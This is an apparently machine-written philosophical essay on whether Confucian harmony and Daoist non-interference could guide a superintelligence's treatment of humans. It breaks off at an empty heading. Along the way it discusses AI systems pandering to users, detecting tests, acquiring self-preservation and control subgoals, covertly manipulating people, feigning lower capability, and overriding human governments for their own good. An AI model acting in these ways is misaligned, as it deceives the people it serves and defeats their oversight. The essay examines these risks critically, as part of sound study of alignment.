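# Confucian harmony and Daoist non-interference as models of how a superintelligence should treat humans

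## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Confucian harmony and Daoist non-interference are ideals from classical Chinese philosophy. Some philosophers and AI researchers now use them to describe how a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, ought to treat humans. Confucian harmony (*he*) is a condition in which parties who differ adjust to one another, so that each contributes and none disappears. Daoist non-interference (*wuwei*) means acting without forcing, so that other things can go their own way. The classical authors addressed much of this advice to rulers, who had power over weaker people. The question is whether the same advice could serve as a specification that engineers could build into a machine and check, or whether it only expresses a wish about what the machine will be like.

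### Superintelligence, alignment and the gap in power

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does not qualify because it was superhuman only at chess. The definition doesn't specify how the machine works or whether it has conscious experience, so a machine could meet it without being capable of the sympathy or shame that the Confucian thinker Mencius put at the root of good conduct.

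Artificial general intelligence is a lower bar than superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on law and artificial persons, states that superintelligence too "remains hypothetical". Superintelligence is also the stated aim of the leading AI companies, according to an Asia Times article by a signatory of an October 2025 public statement that called for a stop to superintelligence research.

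Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims and conduct agree with what people intend or value. Bengio and colleagues list developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole as the people this could mean, and these groups can want different things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) explains that much of the field settles for a narrower definition, under which a system is aligned if it behaves as intended, because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. This is awkward for a Confucian, who judges an act partly by the care behind it, because nobody can yet inspect a machine for care.

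Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why the machine's attitude matters by comparing humans with gorillas. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because the human brain has some capabilities that the gorilla brain lacks. Gorillas have no say in whether their forest is cleared, which depends on what people want and how much they happen to care about gorillas. If machines came to surpass people in general intelligence, Bostrom argues, the fate of humankind would depend on the machines' actions in the same way. He notes that the comparison breaks down in one respect, because humans would build the superintelligence and could try to set its starting conditions, while gorillas had no part in making humans.

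People ordinarily rely on courts, elections and audits, rather than goodwill, to check the powerful. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that such checks presuppose rulers and ruled with roughly comparable minds. A legislature can hand control of interest rates to a central bank because it can watch the bank, judge the results and take the power back. Citizens need to follow an official's reasons to accept them, and to recognise an abuse to contest it. Even trusting an expert's record requires some ability to assess it. If the gap in ability is large enough, these safeguards weaken together because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight.

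Rost applies six conditions of acceptable authority to an imagined superintelligence with a limited governing mandate. It fails four of them structurally, and he thinks better institutions could repair only two of these failures. This is an argument from political theory, with no case to observe, and its strength depends on how wide the gap is. Rost notes that weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger models, which might narrow it. But to the extent that the checks do fail, people have to rely on the stronger party's attitude for the protection the checks used to provide.

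Rost uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom as the absence of any agent's *capacity* for arbitrary interference, whether or not the agent ever uses it. By this definition, a superintelligence's good character is not enough to make people free. A perfectly benevolent superintelligence would still dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. So would one that left everybody alone out of Daoist conviction, since it could start interfering whenever it liked. Someone who cares only about actual interference will find this objection strange.

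### Confucianism and Daoism

Confucianism began with Confucius (551–479 BCE), a teacher whose followers collected his sayings in the *Analects*. Later thinkers developed it, above all Mencius in the fourth century BCE and Xunzi in the third. Its central virtue is humaneness (*ren*), or care for other people. Children learn it at home and extend it outward by degrees, owing the most care to parents and kin, less to strangers, and some to animals. Many duties come from roles, such as those of parent and child or ruler and minister. Each side has duties to the other, so a ruler who neglects the people fails as a ruler. Confucians expect anyone with authority to work on their own character first, through study, ritual and self-examination, and to lead by example more than by punishment. For centuries, imperial China examined candidates for office on Confucian texts, which made the philosophy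 a theory of how educated people should use power as well as a private ethic.

Daoism starts from two books of roughly the same era: the *Daodejing*, which tradition ascribes to a sage called Laozi, and the *Zhuangzi*, which is named after a thinker of the fourth century BCE. *Dao* means "way", here the way the whole world runs. In the *Daodejing*, human beings model themselves on earth, earth on heaven, heaven on the dao, and the dao on *ziran*, the "self-so", which is how a thing goes when nothing outside forces it. So a good ruler does little, and meddling usually makes matters worse, even when well meant. The *Zhuangzi* is more playful and more suspicious of rulers. A religious Daoism with priests, temples and immortals grew up later. Writers on AI draw mainly on the two old books, but the immortals are also mentioned.

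### A village that the river will probably flood

We can compare these ideals using an imaginary case. A superintelligence knows that a river will probably flood a village within ten years, but the villagers want to stay.

The machine could publish what it knows and leave the decision to the village. It could build a levee, with or without asking the villagers. It could try to persuade them, with a skill none of them could match. It could arrange for the school, the clinic and the jobs to move gradually to a town on higher ground, so that the village empties without anyone giving an order. Or it could move people by force.

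The flood is only probable, and the machine may uproot everyone for one that never comes. Ten years leave time for argument and engineering, so the machine cannot claim an emergency. The villagers cannot check the forecast themselves, except perhaps by looking at how earlier forecasts turned out. The machine knows the river better than they do, but that does not settle how to weigh the risk of a flood against the value of living there.

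### Target, forecast or hope

The claim that a superintelligence would live in harmony with the villagers, or with humanity, could mean any of three things, and they need very different evidence.

The claim may describe a **design target**, a property that builders try to give a system and can test for. Casper and Mindermann borrow a sequence from safety engineering, in which engineers specify precisely what properties they want, validate that those properties are desirable, design and build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. For the village, somebody would have to write down which of the machine's possible actions count as harmonious and find out whether the villagers, and other people with a stake, accept that description. Then they would have to train the system and test it, both on floods and on very different situations.

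A mistake in the specification undermines every later step. Casper and Mindermann give the example of chatbots trained to say things that users approve of, which can learn to pander to each user's opinions. A machine trained to keep villagers contented could likewise learn to tell them that the river is safe when it is not. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which makes passing the tests weaker evidence than it seems. A designer therefore needs a specification that survives criticism, good test results, and some reason to believe that the results carry over to a system much more capable than the ones tested.

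The claim may instead be a **forecast** that a superintelligence will treat people harmoniously, whether or not anyone manages to design it that way. A forecast needs a mechanism and at least a rough probability. One old candidate mechanism is that a better mind sees more clearly what is right and acts on it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects this idea with Kantian traditions, and points out that the argument from superintelligence to danger has to assume that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Anyone who predicts harmony has to refute that assumption or supply another mechanism, such as some advantage the machine would gain from keeping people around.

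*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought with a rival forecast. Its members expect a superintelligence outside human control to end human civilisation, and probably human life, though they consider the exact course of events unpredictable. Neither forecast has a precedent. Casper and Mindermann call the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", but add that researchers can now measure some of the contributing factors, such as whether a system resists shutdown. For harmony, researchers could measure how systems treat weaker parties as the systems grow more capable. A steady trend would be some evidence for the harmony forecast, though extrapolating it to superintelligence would still go far beyond the data.

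Or the claim may be a **hope about character**, the expectation that a superintelligence will turn out considerate, without any method for making it so. This claim needs much less support. A writer has to show only that a machine could have such a character and that it would be good to have, and moral philosophy can contribute to both. There is nothing wrong with such a hope, but it cannot justify a decision. If a government hands its flood defences to a superintelligence because it trusts the machine to be considerate, it is predicting how the machine will behave and needs evidence for that prediction.

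### Why many Chinese philosophers are less alarmed

Part of the appeal of these traditions is that people who know them well often seem calmer about the danger AI poses to human existence. Bing Song offers an explanation in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*. Song directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation, and edited a volume in which Chinese philosophers and scientists discuss AI. The institute lists among the volume's chapters one by the AI researcher Yi Zeng on building a harmonious society of humans and AI. Song finds plenty of worry about other matters. Confucian scholars seem to her the most alarmed, because robots that care for the old or stand in for relatives threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests.

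Song's explanation begins with the place of human beings in the cosmos. China's three great traditions, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, do not put them at the top. The *Book of Changes*, an ancient classic on which both Confucians and Daoists draw, is the source of a triad of heaven, earth and humanity, in which people flourish by fitting in with the other two. People have always shared the world with beings more capable than themselves in some respects, and in a tradition full of immortals a digital super-being might be one more. Song sees that the same outlook can also support restraining AI, because AI is not natural and respect for natural ways of life may require people to guide it and sometimes suppress it. She reports that many philosophers in China advocate this.

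She then points to the expectation of change in the *Book of Changes*, where every situation is a stage on the way to another, so an uncertain future seems normal rather than something to correct. Her last reason is that all three traditions put self-cultivation first, holding that social good begins with people working on themselves. Many Chinese philosophers therefore think the central problem with AI lies in human beings, who cannot expect to make a morally sound machine while they remain greedy and competitive.

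Song adds that many of these philosophers are not convinced that machine intelligence will exceed that of humans. If that is why they are calm, their calm is not evidence of how a superintelligence would treat humans. Their doubt also dates from well before the present generation of systems, since the discussions behind Song's volume began in late 2017. Some participants were worried, however. Gan Chunsong, a Confucian, feared that conscious robots might use their superiority to protect their own interests, and Zhao Tingyang wanted people to stop developing any AI able to reflect on itself.

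More fundamentally, Song's three reasons describe how human beings might regard a superior machine, not how it would regard them. The villagers may believe that people are a modest part of the cosmos, that all things change and that virtue begins with cultivating oneself, and the machine may still clear the village to use the land. Only the point about self-cultivation bears on how the machine would treat people, and only if its makers' virtues pass into what they make.

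### Claims about cultures and claims about machines

Krikke (2025) makes a bolder version of the cultural argument in *China’s Cultural Advantage in the AI Age*, an Asia Times article. He argues that the societies best placed to steer superintelligence will be the most culturally prepared, not the most technologically advanced, and that China's Confucian and Daoist inheritance makes it better prepared than most. He builds on the American futurist Lawrence Taub, who expected machines to take over most work and people to search for meaning as a result. Krikke thinks a civilisation that has asked for two thousand years what a human being is for should manage that transition more gracefully. On the problem of control, he thinks it would ask how the machine can serve the long-term flourishing of the whole, whereas Western liberals ask how to protect the individual's freedom from the machine.

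Krikke reports that William Kelly, a scholar of Taub's work, expects East Asia to face the same spiritual void as the West once compulsory work ends. Krikke replies that China leads in 57 of 64 critical technologies by an Australian think tank's count, which is an odd defence of a thesis that ranked culture above technology. He also sees a danger on his own side, that a tired elite might use Confucian language to disguise a permanent bureaucratic hierarchy. Big Think gives a reason for caution about the whole genre. It says that attitudes to AI in China are ambivalent and contradictory, and that talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese thought can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

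Even if Krikke is right about the cultures, his claim is about how people would use and govern a superintelligence. It assumes that they could steer it, which Bostrom's comparison with gorillas puts in doubt. A claim about what the machine would value needs different evidence. A culture might influence a machine's values through the people who write its specification or through the texts used to train it, and researchers can test whether either route works. Neither route depends on where the machine comes from, so a laboratory in California could train a system on the *Analects*, and a Confucian ministry could commission one that turns out not to hold Confucian values.

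## Confucian harmony and how it differs from agreement

The Confucian classics contrast harmony with sameness (*tong*), in which the parties simply agree or become alike. Yan Ying, a minister of the state of Qi who died around 500 BCE, explains the difference most fully in a speech in the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle that became a Confucian classic. *Mixing water with water* (2013), a history teacher's post on the blog Frog in Well, reprints the speech in David Schaberg's translation.

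When a minister named Ju hurries to join the duke of Qi after a hunt, the duke remarks that Ju alone is in harmony with him. Yan Ying answers that Ju is merely the same as the duke, and compares harmony to making a stew. The cook combines fish and meat with water, fire, salt, vinegar and plums, strengthening whatever is too weak and toning down whatever is too strong. Yan Ying says a ruler and a minister should work in the same way. If the duke approves a flawed plan, the minister should point out the flaw so that the plan improves, and if the duke rejects a plan that has some merit, the minister should point out the merit. Ju just repeats the duke's yes or no, which Yan Ying compares to seasoning water with more water and serving a dish nobody would want to eat.

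Shi Bo, a scholar-minister of the eighth century BCE, argued in the *Guoyu*, an early collection of speeches, that harmony produces things and sameness does not. His reason for valuing variety was practical, since a kingdom without it comes to a dead end. Dellios and Ferguson (2011), in *Harmony and humane governance*, quote Edmund Ryden's translation of the speech, in which the early kings looked for talent wherever they could find it "so as to increase variety", because nobody listens to voices that are all the same. China Youth Daily's *Harmony Begets New Things* (2025) interprets Shi Bo's claim about harmony as requiring people in power to preserve what is distinctive in different people and things.

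Confucius made harmony a matter of personal character too. In *Analects* 13.23, the cultivated person harmonises without seeking sameness, while the petty person seeks sameness without harmonising. The *Doctrine of the Mean* extends the idea to the whole world, where all things grow side by side without harming one another. *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (Li, 2008) explains that people who fully realise their own nature and the natures of other things can help heaven and earth to nourish everything.

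The classics accept some sameness. Confucius advised against making plans with people who follow a different road, and a later Confucian utopia is called *datong*, or "great unity". Even a stew of different ingredients contains only things that people can eat. So harmony between humans and a machine would need some common ground, which might not exist if the machine's aims were too alien.

### Chenyang Li's account

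The philosopher Chenyang Li has developed these passages into a modern theory. *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony* (2006) examines how harmony relates to sameness and strife, and his book *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2013) expands the account. Li challenges a Western tendency to understand "harmony" as accord or conformity. Karl Popper thought that Plato's ideal of a society without conflict led to totalitarianism, and Max Weber took Confucians to want people to fit themselves into a fixed cosmic order. Li thinks Weber misread the Confucians, because in Li's interpretation there is no finished order to fit into and the parties have to make one as they go.

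Li lists five features of harmony. The parties differ, and their differences create tension. They respond by coordinating, each making allowances for the others while staying sound itself. Coordination changes them and gives each one better conditions in which to flourish. The process never finishes, because a harmony that nobody renews goes stale. For judging a particular relation, we can reduce the list to four conditions:

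- **Difference:** the parties remain distinct.
- **Mutual adjustment:** each gives way to the others in some respects.
- **Contribution:** each adds something to a result from which all can benefit.
- **Continual repair:** the parties keep correcting the relation as circumstances change.

Li also holds that harmony can only be defined qualitatively, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to score it.

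A review of *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews applies the idea of harmony to two roommates. You want to work in the living room from eight to ten, and your roommate wants to watch television there. You could give up your work and watch too, force your roommate out, or each take three evenings a week and toss a coin for Sunday. Sharing the room this way is the most harmonious option because both people keep their purposes and give something up.

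Li does not make affection a condition of harmony, and thinks even unfriendly parties can achieve it. This helps designers, who can observe whether a machine adjusts but cannot yet check whether it cares. In *Confucian Harmony from an African Perspective* (2016), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz ties harmony more closely to care, arguing that a large part of living harmoniously with others is acting for their good. By that standard, a machine that kept to a fair timetable out of indifference would fall short.

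In the classical image of harmony as a stew, a cook adjusts the ingredients, which do not adjust to one another. Dellios and Ferguson note that by the Tang dynasty people could view the emperor as a "Grand Harmonizer" who brought order to the realm. A superintelligence that saw itself as the cook could skillfully arrange human lives without consulting anyone and call the result harmony. Li's mutual adjustment excludes this, since it requires even the strongest party to adjust to the others. Anyone who applies the stew image to AI has to say whether the AI is the cook or an ingredient.

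A related difficulty is that harmony in the whole can depend on harm to its parts. In *New Book by Chenyang Li*, an online discussion at Warp, Weft, and Way, Li gave the example of wolves returning to Yellowstone. A wolf that kills its prey is not in harmony with it, but the killing helps to maintain harmony in nature at large. Li conceded that any such holistic view has trouble protecting individuals properly. People would have good reason to worry if a superintelligence held this view, since they might be the individuals harmed. Metz replies that someone who simply maximised harmony could kill one innocent person to give organs to four others. He thinks a Confucian should relate harmoniously to each individual and never sacrifice that to the harmony of the group. This version also fits the *Doctrine of the Mean* better, and it is the only one that people could safely ask a superintelligence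 to adopt.

### What people could contribute

Yan Ying's good minister is useful because he sees what the duke has missed. People would struggle to do this for a machine that outdoes them in almost every domain. A weaker judge can still help a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. For example, a farmer may know that a drainage channel on the machine's map collapsed years ago. But the machine would miss fewer such things as it improved, so people would be less able to help it in this way.

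The recipe suggests a better answer. Salt belongs in the stew because of what it is, not because it is better than fish at something, and some human contributions work the same way. Only the villagers can consent to leave their village or forgive a wrong done to them. A machine might predict their consent perfectly, but they would still not have given it. They can therefore make this contribution however capable the machine is. However, it will matter only to a machine that already cares what people decide for themselves. Shi Bo's kings needed variety for their kingdoms to survive, and a superintelligence may have no comparable need of people.

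Being useful to a superintelligence would not be enough to give humans a part in the harmony. Xunzi asked why humans can put oxen and horses to work despite being weaker than oxen and slower than horses. He answered that humans can form communities with a proper division of roles, and that the resulting harmony makes them strong. The oxen contribute a great deal, but they have no part in the harmony. Several machines could likewise cooperate with one another and use people as people use oxen. The contribution condition therefore has to mean contributing as a party whose own good and objections count.

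Metz describes another source of protection in many sub-Saharan African traditions, which hold that every human life has an inviolable worth and that this gives others a reason to seek harmony with anyone who is willing. He says such dignity is not central to Confucian ethics, which more often bases a person's moral claims on the capacity for virtue. A designer who expects people to have little to offer a superintelligence should probably add a principle of inviolable worth to harmony, because harmony alone makes people's place depend too much on what they contribute.

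### Adjustment at very different speeds

A superintelligence could revise its plans thousands of times between two meetings of a village council. If it used this speed to adapt to every wish the villagers expressed, it would be like Ju, who agreed with whatever the duke said. Li compares harmony to rocks and water in a river, where both have their way and both give way somewhat. Over a long period, however, the water erodes the rock even though it always yields to it. A superintelligence might similarly appear to yield to the villagers while slowly changing what they want.

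One way to check whether adjustment is mutual is to ask whether the plan would have changed if the weaker party had wanted something else. If the machine would have reached the same plan whatever the villagers said, their answers only helped it to present the plan. If the villagers changed their minds, they should be able to learn how the machine influenced them and still endorse the change. Both checks take time, so the machine has to leave a proposal unchanged long enough for the villagers to understand it, argue about it and reply. Li describes harmony as a constraint on every party, and for the machine much of that constraint would be waiting. It would have time to wait in the village, where the flood may be ten years off. In an emergency it would not, so the two sides would have to adjust to each other beforehand, by agreeing on what the machine may do when there is no time to ask.

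Li's requirement that the parties transform each other creates a further problem for builders, who want to verify a system before release. That verification means less if the system's values later shift through years of dealing with people. Builders could try to let the machine's plans and habits change while keeping its commitment to the four conditions fixed. This would fall short of the full mutual transformation Li describes, but it would be much easier to check.

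### When "harmony" means silence

The main objection to the ideal is that governments have used it to silence people. From 2004 onward the Chinese leadership under Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society", officially to address inequality and other threats to social stability. The China Media Project recounts that censorship continued, and internet users soon began to say that a censor who deleted a post had "harmonised" it. They also spoke of "river crabs", because the Chinese word sounds like the word for harmony. China Digital Times' *River crab* explains that the pun was also insulting, because "crab" was already slang for a bully.

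*Harmony as language policy in China* (Wang et al., 2012) traces the Chinese state's slogan of "harmony" to the Confucian ideal and finds that the word had come to mean the state's maintenance and enforcement of order. Yet in 2005 Hu Jintao had told the United Nations that a harmonious world should preserve the diversity of civilisations "in the spirit of equality and openness". The Hoover Institution quotes very similar language from an October 1989 speech, given a few months after Deng Xiaoping's crackdown.

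Li replies that this is sameness, or domination, under another name. Li's *Community without Harmony?* defines domination as control by force or by the open or implied threat of bad consequences. Domination can produce order and even peace, but the parties do not engage with one another in a way that benefits them all, and there is too little equity between them. Li thinks Ju agreed with the duke out of fear, a wish to please, or both. The reply has good support in the classics, since Yan Ying made the same complaint to a ruler's face. The censors whom critics cite misuse the word "harmony", as the duke did.

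The reply is not enough as a safeguard, though. The duke seems to have believed that he and Ju were in harmony, and he learned otherwise only because a minister dared to tell him and he was willing to listen. Earlier in the same *Zuozhuan* entry, the duke has a gamekeeper seized for ignoring a summons, then releases him when the man explains that the duke had used the wrong signal. In both stories the weaker man depends on the duke's willingness to listen. A superintelligence that could decide which objections were useful tension and which were discord would be in the duke's position, and the villagers could hardly force it to listen. Li himself says that the line between harmony and domination is not always clear and that powerful people sometimes blur it on purpose.

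Li's definition of domination also misses some cases that matter for AI. A machine could get people to agree without force or threats, by persuading them with superhuman skill or quietly rearranging their circumstances. Li could still object that nobody had really engaged with the villagers, but they might feel fully consulted, and an outside observer would find no sign of fear.

In the discussion on Warp, Weft, and Way, one reader asked about a regime that creates harmony for some people at the expense of others, such as the slaveholding American South. Li answered that this would not be harmony as he understands it. His answer clarifies what the word means but does not help the people who live under such a regime. Another reader more usefully pointed to trials, elections and academic debates, which let people oppose one another vigorously within limits that everyone knows in advance, so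 nobody has to fear where a dispute will end. Li doubted that every harmony needs such contests, citing the family as an exception, but he accepted that Confucian harmony has room for them, with ritual setting the limits.

For a superintelligence, this would mean a rule that protects dissent whether or not the machine regards it as discord. The machine could answer dissenters, but it could not delete or bury what they said or punish them for saying it. The rule alone would not ensure that the machine obeyed it, and Rost's argument that people lose their ordinary checks across a wide gap in ability still applies. But builders could at least test whether a system obeys the rule. An instruction to promote harmony and avoid discord gives them nothing so definite to test, and it invites the abuse that the critics describe.

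### What harmony requires in the village

Yan Ying's advice about speaking up applies almost directly to the village by the river. The machine must tell the villagers that a flood is likely, how sure it is, and what is wrong with their plan to stay, even if they would rather not hear it. It must also point out the merits of a plan that others have dismissed. If the regional government wants to clear the village, the machine should tell the officials what the villagers would lose and which of their arguments are sound.

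The machine must not bargain over the forecast. Roommates who disagree about what to do can divide the week between them, but the chance of a flood is a question of fact. If the machine puts it at 80 per cent and the village council says 20, announcing 50 would be a polite falsehood. In a related point, the Notre Dame reviewer argues against Li that people who work out a new way of living together are usually also finding out what is true. The machine can show the villagers its past forecasts and help them choose an outside expert to examine its reasoning.

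The machine should offer a plan that neither side had at the start. It might propose moving the school and the clinic uphill now, raising the houses nearest the water, and keeping the fields and the graveyard where they are. The villagers would decide which places matter most and share in the design and the work. After each flood season, both sides would use the new measurements to reconsider the plan. This meets all four conditions, although it may cost more than moving everyone and save fewer lives.

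The machine would have to give up some of its most effective methods. It could not build a levee in secret or let jobs move to another town until everyone had left the village. It would argue openly and avoid persuasion that nobody in the village could resist. If some families want to leave, it should help them go without using their departure to pressure the rest. Metz's insistence on each individual matters most for the children, who did not choose to live on a flood plain and whom a majority vote does not protect.

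Suppose the villagers understand all this and still refuse to move or to raise their houses. The machine can keep warning them, keep boats ready and try again next year, but harmony does not clearly settle who makes the final decision. Metz points out that Li, in other work, appears to prefer government by the most qualified to democracy. On that principle the machine would decide, since it knows the most. The African conception of harmony that Metz compares with Li's requires people to share power and rules out subordination, so the machine could not move the villagers against their will. Li's own demand for equity also weighs against forcing them, but he developed it for relations among human beings, whose abilities differ far less from one another's than from the machine's.

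## Which role a superintelligence would hold towards people

For a Confucian, whether a superintelligence may overrule villagers who refuse to move depends on its role towards them. A father may do things that a minister may not, and a friend may do less than either. So anyone who wants to give a superintelligence role duties must specify its role. Writers on AI have suggested servant, adviser, child, mother and friend, which would require very different machines.

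### The five relationships

The classic list of roles comes from Mencius 3A4 (*Teng Wen Gong I*, in Chinese and English at the Chinese Text Project). An admirer of Xu Xing argues there that good rulers plough and cook for themselves. Mencius answers that governing leaves no time for ploughing, and recalls a great flood in the time of the sage king Yao. Yu, the official who dug channels for the rivers, was away for eight years and passed his own door three times without going in. Once the people had land and grain, the sage Shun worried that without teaching they would live almost like animals. He appointed a minister to teach them affection between father and son, righteousness between ruler and minister, separate functions for husband and wife, order between old and young, and fidelity between friends.

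Confucians see the family as the place where people learn their other roles. Zhu (2023) explains in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that being a good child is the model for being a loyal minister. A superintelligence would have no childhood in which to learn its role this way, unless its training counts as one.

In his answer to Xu Xing, Mencius quotes a saying that those who work with their minds govern those who work with their strength, who feed them in return. A superintelligence would do mental work better than any human ruler, so by this division of labour it should govern instead of people. But Mencius also says the minister of instruction was ordered to encourage and support people until they became "possessors of themselves". If that is the purpose of government, a machine that governed well but left people unable to manage anything would fail at it.

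### A servant without interests of its own

In *Just Hierarchy* (2020), the political theorist Daniel Bell and his co-author Wang Pei defend some inequalities of rank and set different standards for different relationships. They summarise them in *The Case for Hierarchy* (Palladium, 2020). Rulers must benefit the people they rule, and relations between strong and weak states must benefit both. Humans may rank above animals but must not be cruel to them. Machines should serve humans "without any regard for the machine's interests", and Bell and Wang say they should be our slaves.

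Zhu traces this view to Marx, who imagined a society in which machines do the necessary work and people are free to develop as they like. Bell and Wang expect AI to cause only ethical dilemmas in the short to medium term. For the long term, they want "a strong and capable pro-human organization" to keep humans in command. Zhu compares them with Joanna Bryson, who argued in 2010 that robots should be servants that people own, partly because treating robots as persons takes money and attention away from real people.

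Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, gives the servant the Confucian purpose of leaving people more time for one another. A self-driving car lets a family talk on the way. A robot that looks after old people could be ugly, so that they don't become attached to it. An AI teacher is a second-best choice for places without human teachers, because part of a good teacher's work is to eat, drink and sing with the students after class. These are sensible suggestions about how people should use machines, but none involves a machine that people could not overrule.

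As a servant, the machine owes people obedience and they owe it nothing. A servant who only obeys cannot correct a bad order, which was Yan Ying's complaint about Ju. The arrangement also lasts only while people stay in control. Bell and Wang's pro-human organisation would have to supervise something far more capable than its members, and Rost argues that supervision fails when the difference in capability is that large. If supervision did fail, the machine would have learned from its makers that those of higher rank may ignore the interests of those below them.

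### A minister who objects

A minister also serves, but has a duty to speak up when the ruler is wrong, and may know far more than the ruler does. In the Chinese Text Project's *Liang Hui Wang II*, Mencius tells King Xuan of Qi that the king would hire a jade-cutter to cut a precious stone, yet tells people who have spent years studying government to forget what they have learned and follow him (1B9). In another conversation on the Chinese Text Project, Mencius says that a ruler who will achieve great things has ministers whom he does not summon, and goes to them when he wants their advice (2B2).

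A Confucian minister owes the ruler honesty and loyalty, and the ruler owes the minister a real hearing. The minister may know more than the ruler, but the ruler makes the final decision. Many people would want the same arrangement with a superintelligence. In *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, Seok (2024) comes close to proposing it when he lists adviser among the roles whose duties an AI could learn.

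The Confucian tradition also contains a dangerous exception. In Eno's (2016) translation of the *Mencius*, a disciple asks whether any worthy minister may banish an unworthy ruler, as the Shang chief minister Yi Yin banished the young king Taijia until he improved (7A31). Mencius replies that a minister with Yi Yin's integrity may, but that for anyone else it would be usurpation. A machine that accepted this precedent could suspend foolish human governments for their own good, and it would judge its own integrity, so its builders would have to leave the exception out.

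A safer last resort would be to resign, as Mencius did. Eno recounts that the king of Qi apparently lured him into seeming to approve a war against the state of Yan, and that Mencius resigned. A machine could likewise refuse to work on a plan that it thought would drown people, while leaving the decision to the village council. But if the machine ran the flood defences, resigning during a storm would be a threat, so it would have to give notice and hand over its work in good order.

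### A child that outgrows its parents

In *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-Intelligent Child?*, Berggruen (2021) expects humans and machines to evolve into a hybrid, so he thinks it misleading to ask whether AI will be our servant or our master. He argues that AIs are our descendants and carry our prejudices as well as our generosity, so people have a parent's duty to raise them carefully. In turn, he thinks the machines should have filial piety, or reverence for parents, so that they still turn to their elders for wisdom and love even when they can sustain themselves. He cites Confucius's remark that people feed dogs and horses too, so feeding one's parents without respecting them is not enough. Yi Zeng similarly compares early AI with a child.

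Filial piety requires more than obedience. In the Chinese Text Project's *Gaozi II*, Mencius says that a child who does not complain about a parent's great fault is unfilial, and so is one who frets about a small fault (6B3). Yet he also warns fathers and sons against reproving each other about goodness, in a passage that IntraText reproduces (4A18). He says that a father who teaches his own son ends up angry, and the son answers that his father does not behave correctly himself, so the ancients taught one another's sons. A superintelligence might similarly object that the company training it to be unselfish is itself racing its rivals.

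It is also unclear who the parents are. Berggruen wants the machine to revere the whole human species. Mencius, however, denied that anyone loves a neighbour's baby as much as a brother's child. He was arguing with Yi Zhi, a Mohist, whose school taught equal care for all (3A5). Mencius also said that if Shun's father had killed a man, Shun would have let the law take its course, then secretly carried his father off to the seashore and forgotten the empire (7A35). A machine as devoted to its makers as Shun was to his father might help them escape justice. Devotion spread evenly over eight billion people would no longer be filial piety as Mencius understood it.

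Even devoted children sometimes make decisions for their parents. Bell and Wang's essay in Palladium describes a complete reversal of roles when an old parent has Alzheimer's disease and the adult children take charge. To a superintelligence, every human might seem to need this kind of help. A loving son may move his mother out of a house that floods even though she wants to stay, and a filial superintelligence could move a whole village against its residents' wishes.

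### A mother and her babies

At a conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed reversing the roles of people and AI. He called for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*). He argued that any smart AI agent will soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so developers should make AI sympathetic to people instead of trying to dominate it (Fortune, 2025). The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Futurism, *Mommy Issues*).

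Hinton is right to look for a motive that would last after people had lost the power to enforce anything. But a baby's control is narrow. Its cries bring food and comfort, but it has no say in where the family lives. Villagers with this much control would be safe and warm, but they could not choose which town they lived in.

Babies also grow up. Bell and Wang defend hierarchies of age partly because children eventually gain the authority their parents had. They consider a hierarchy bad when it becomes fixed or benefits only those at the top. People could not expect to catch up with a superintelligence, so they would remain its babies for good. By Bell and Wang's standard, this counts against the arrangement even if the mother is kind.

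Confucians have long called a good ruler the parent of the people, but Mencius said rulers must earn the name (1B7). If all the courtiers and senior officers say a man deserves death, the ruler must not act. If all the people say so, he must look into the case himself and act only if he finds they are right. Unlike a mother moving her baby, he needs both the people's judgement and evidence before he acts.

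Mencius also thought love was not enough without respect. In Eno's translation of 7A37, feeding someone without love is treating them like a pig, and loving someone without respect is "like raising a domesticated animal". A machine with only a mother's affection might keep people as pets. It would also need to respect them, for example by letting adults take risks they understand.

### A friend whom people could leave

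Friendship is the only one of the five relationships that does not usually rank the parties. Seok observes that today's AI systems mostly treat users generically and anonymously, and suggests they could learn the particular duties of a friend or companion. Friends owe each other fidelity, so a superintelligence in this role would have to keep its word and tell the truth, and people would have to deal honestly with it.

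Bell regards emotional attachment to a machine as an illusion. Zhu replies that a robot working with autistic children often has to seem human to do its job. He admits that parents may then trust it too much and let it judge for them. One remedy he considers is to have the robot visibly fail or refuse some tasks. This would be a strange remedy for a superintelligence, because it would be pretending to be less capable than it is.

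People also need to be able to end the friendship. Mencius asked King Xuan what a man should do if he left his wife and children with a friend and returned to find them cold and hungry (1B6). The king said the man should drop the friend, and that a chief judge who could not control his officers should be dismissed. When Mencius asked what to do if the whole kingdom was badly governed, the king looked around and changed the subject. The villagers can drop the machine as a friend only if their clinic and flood warnings work without it. If they depend on it for everything, it is in the king's position even if they call it a friend.

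### The large state that serves a small one

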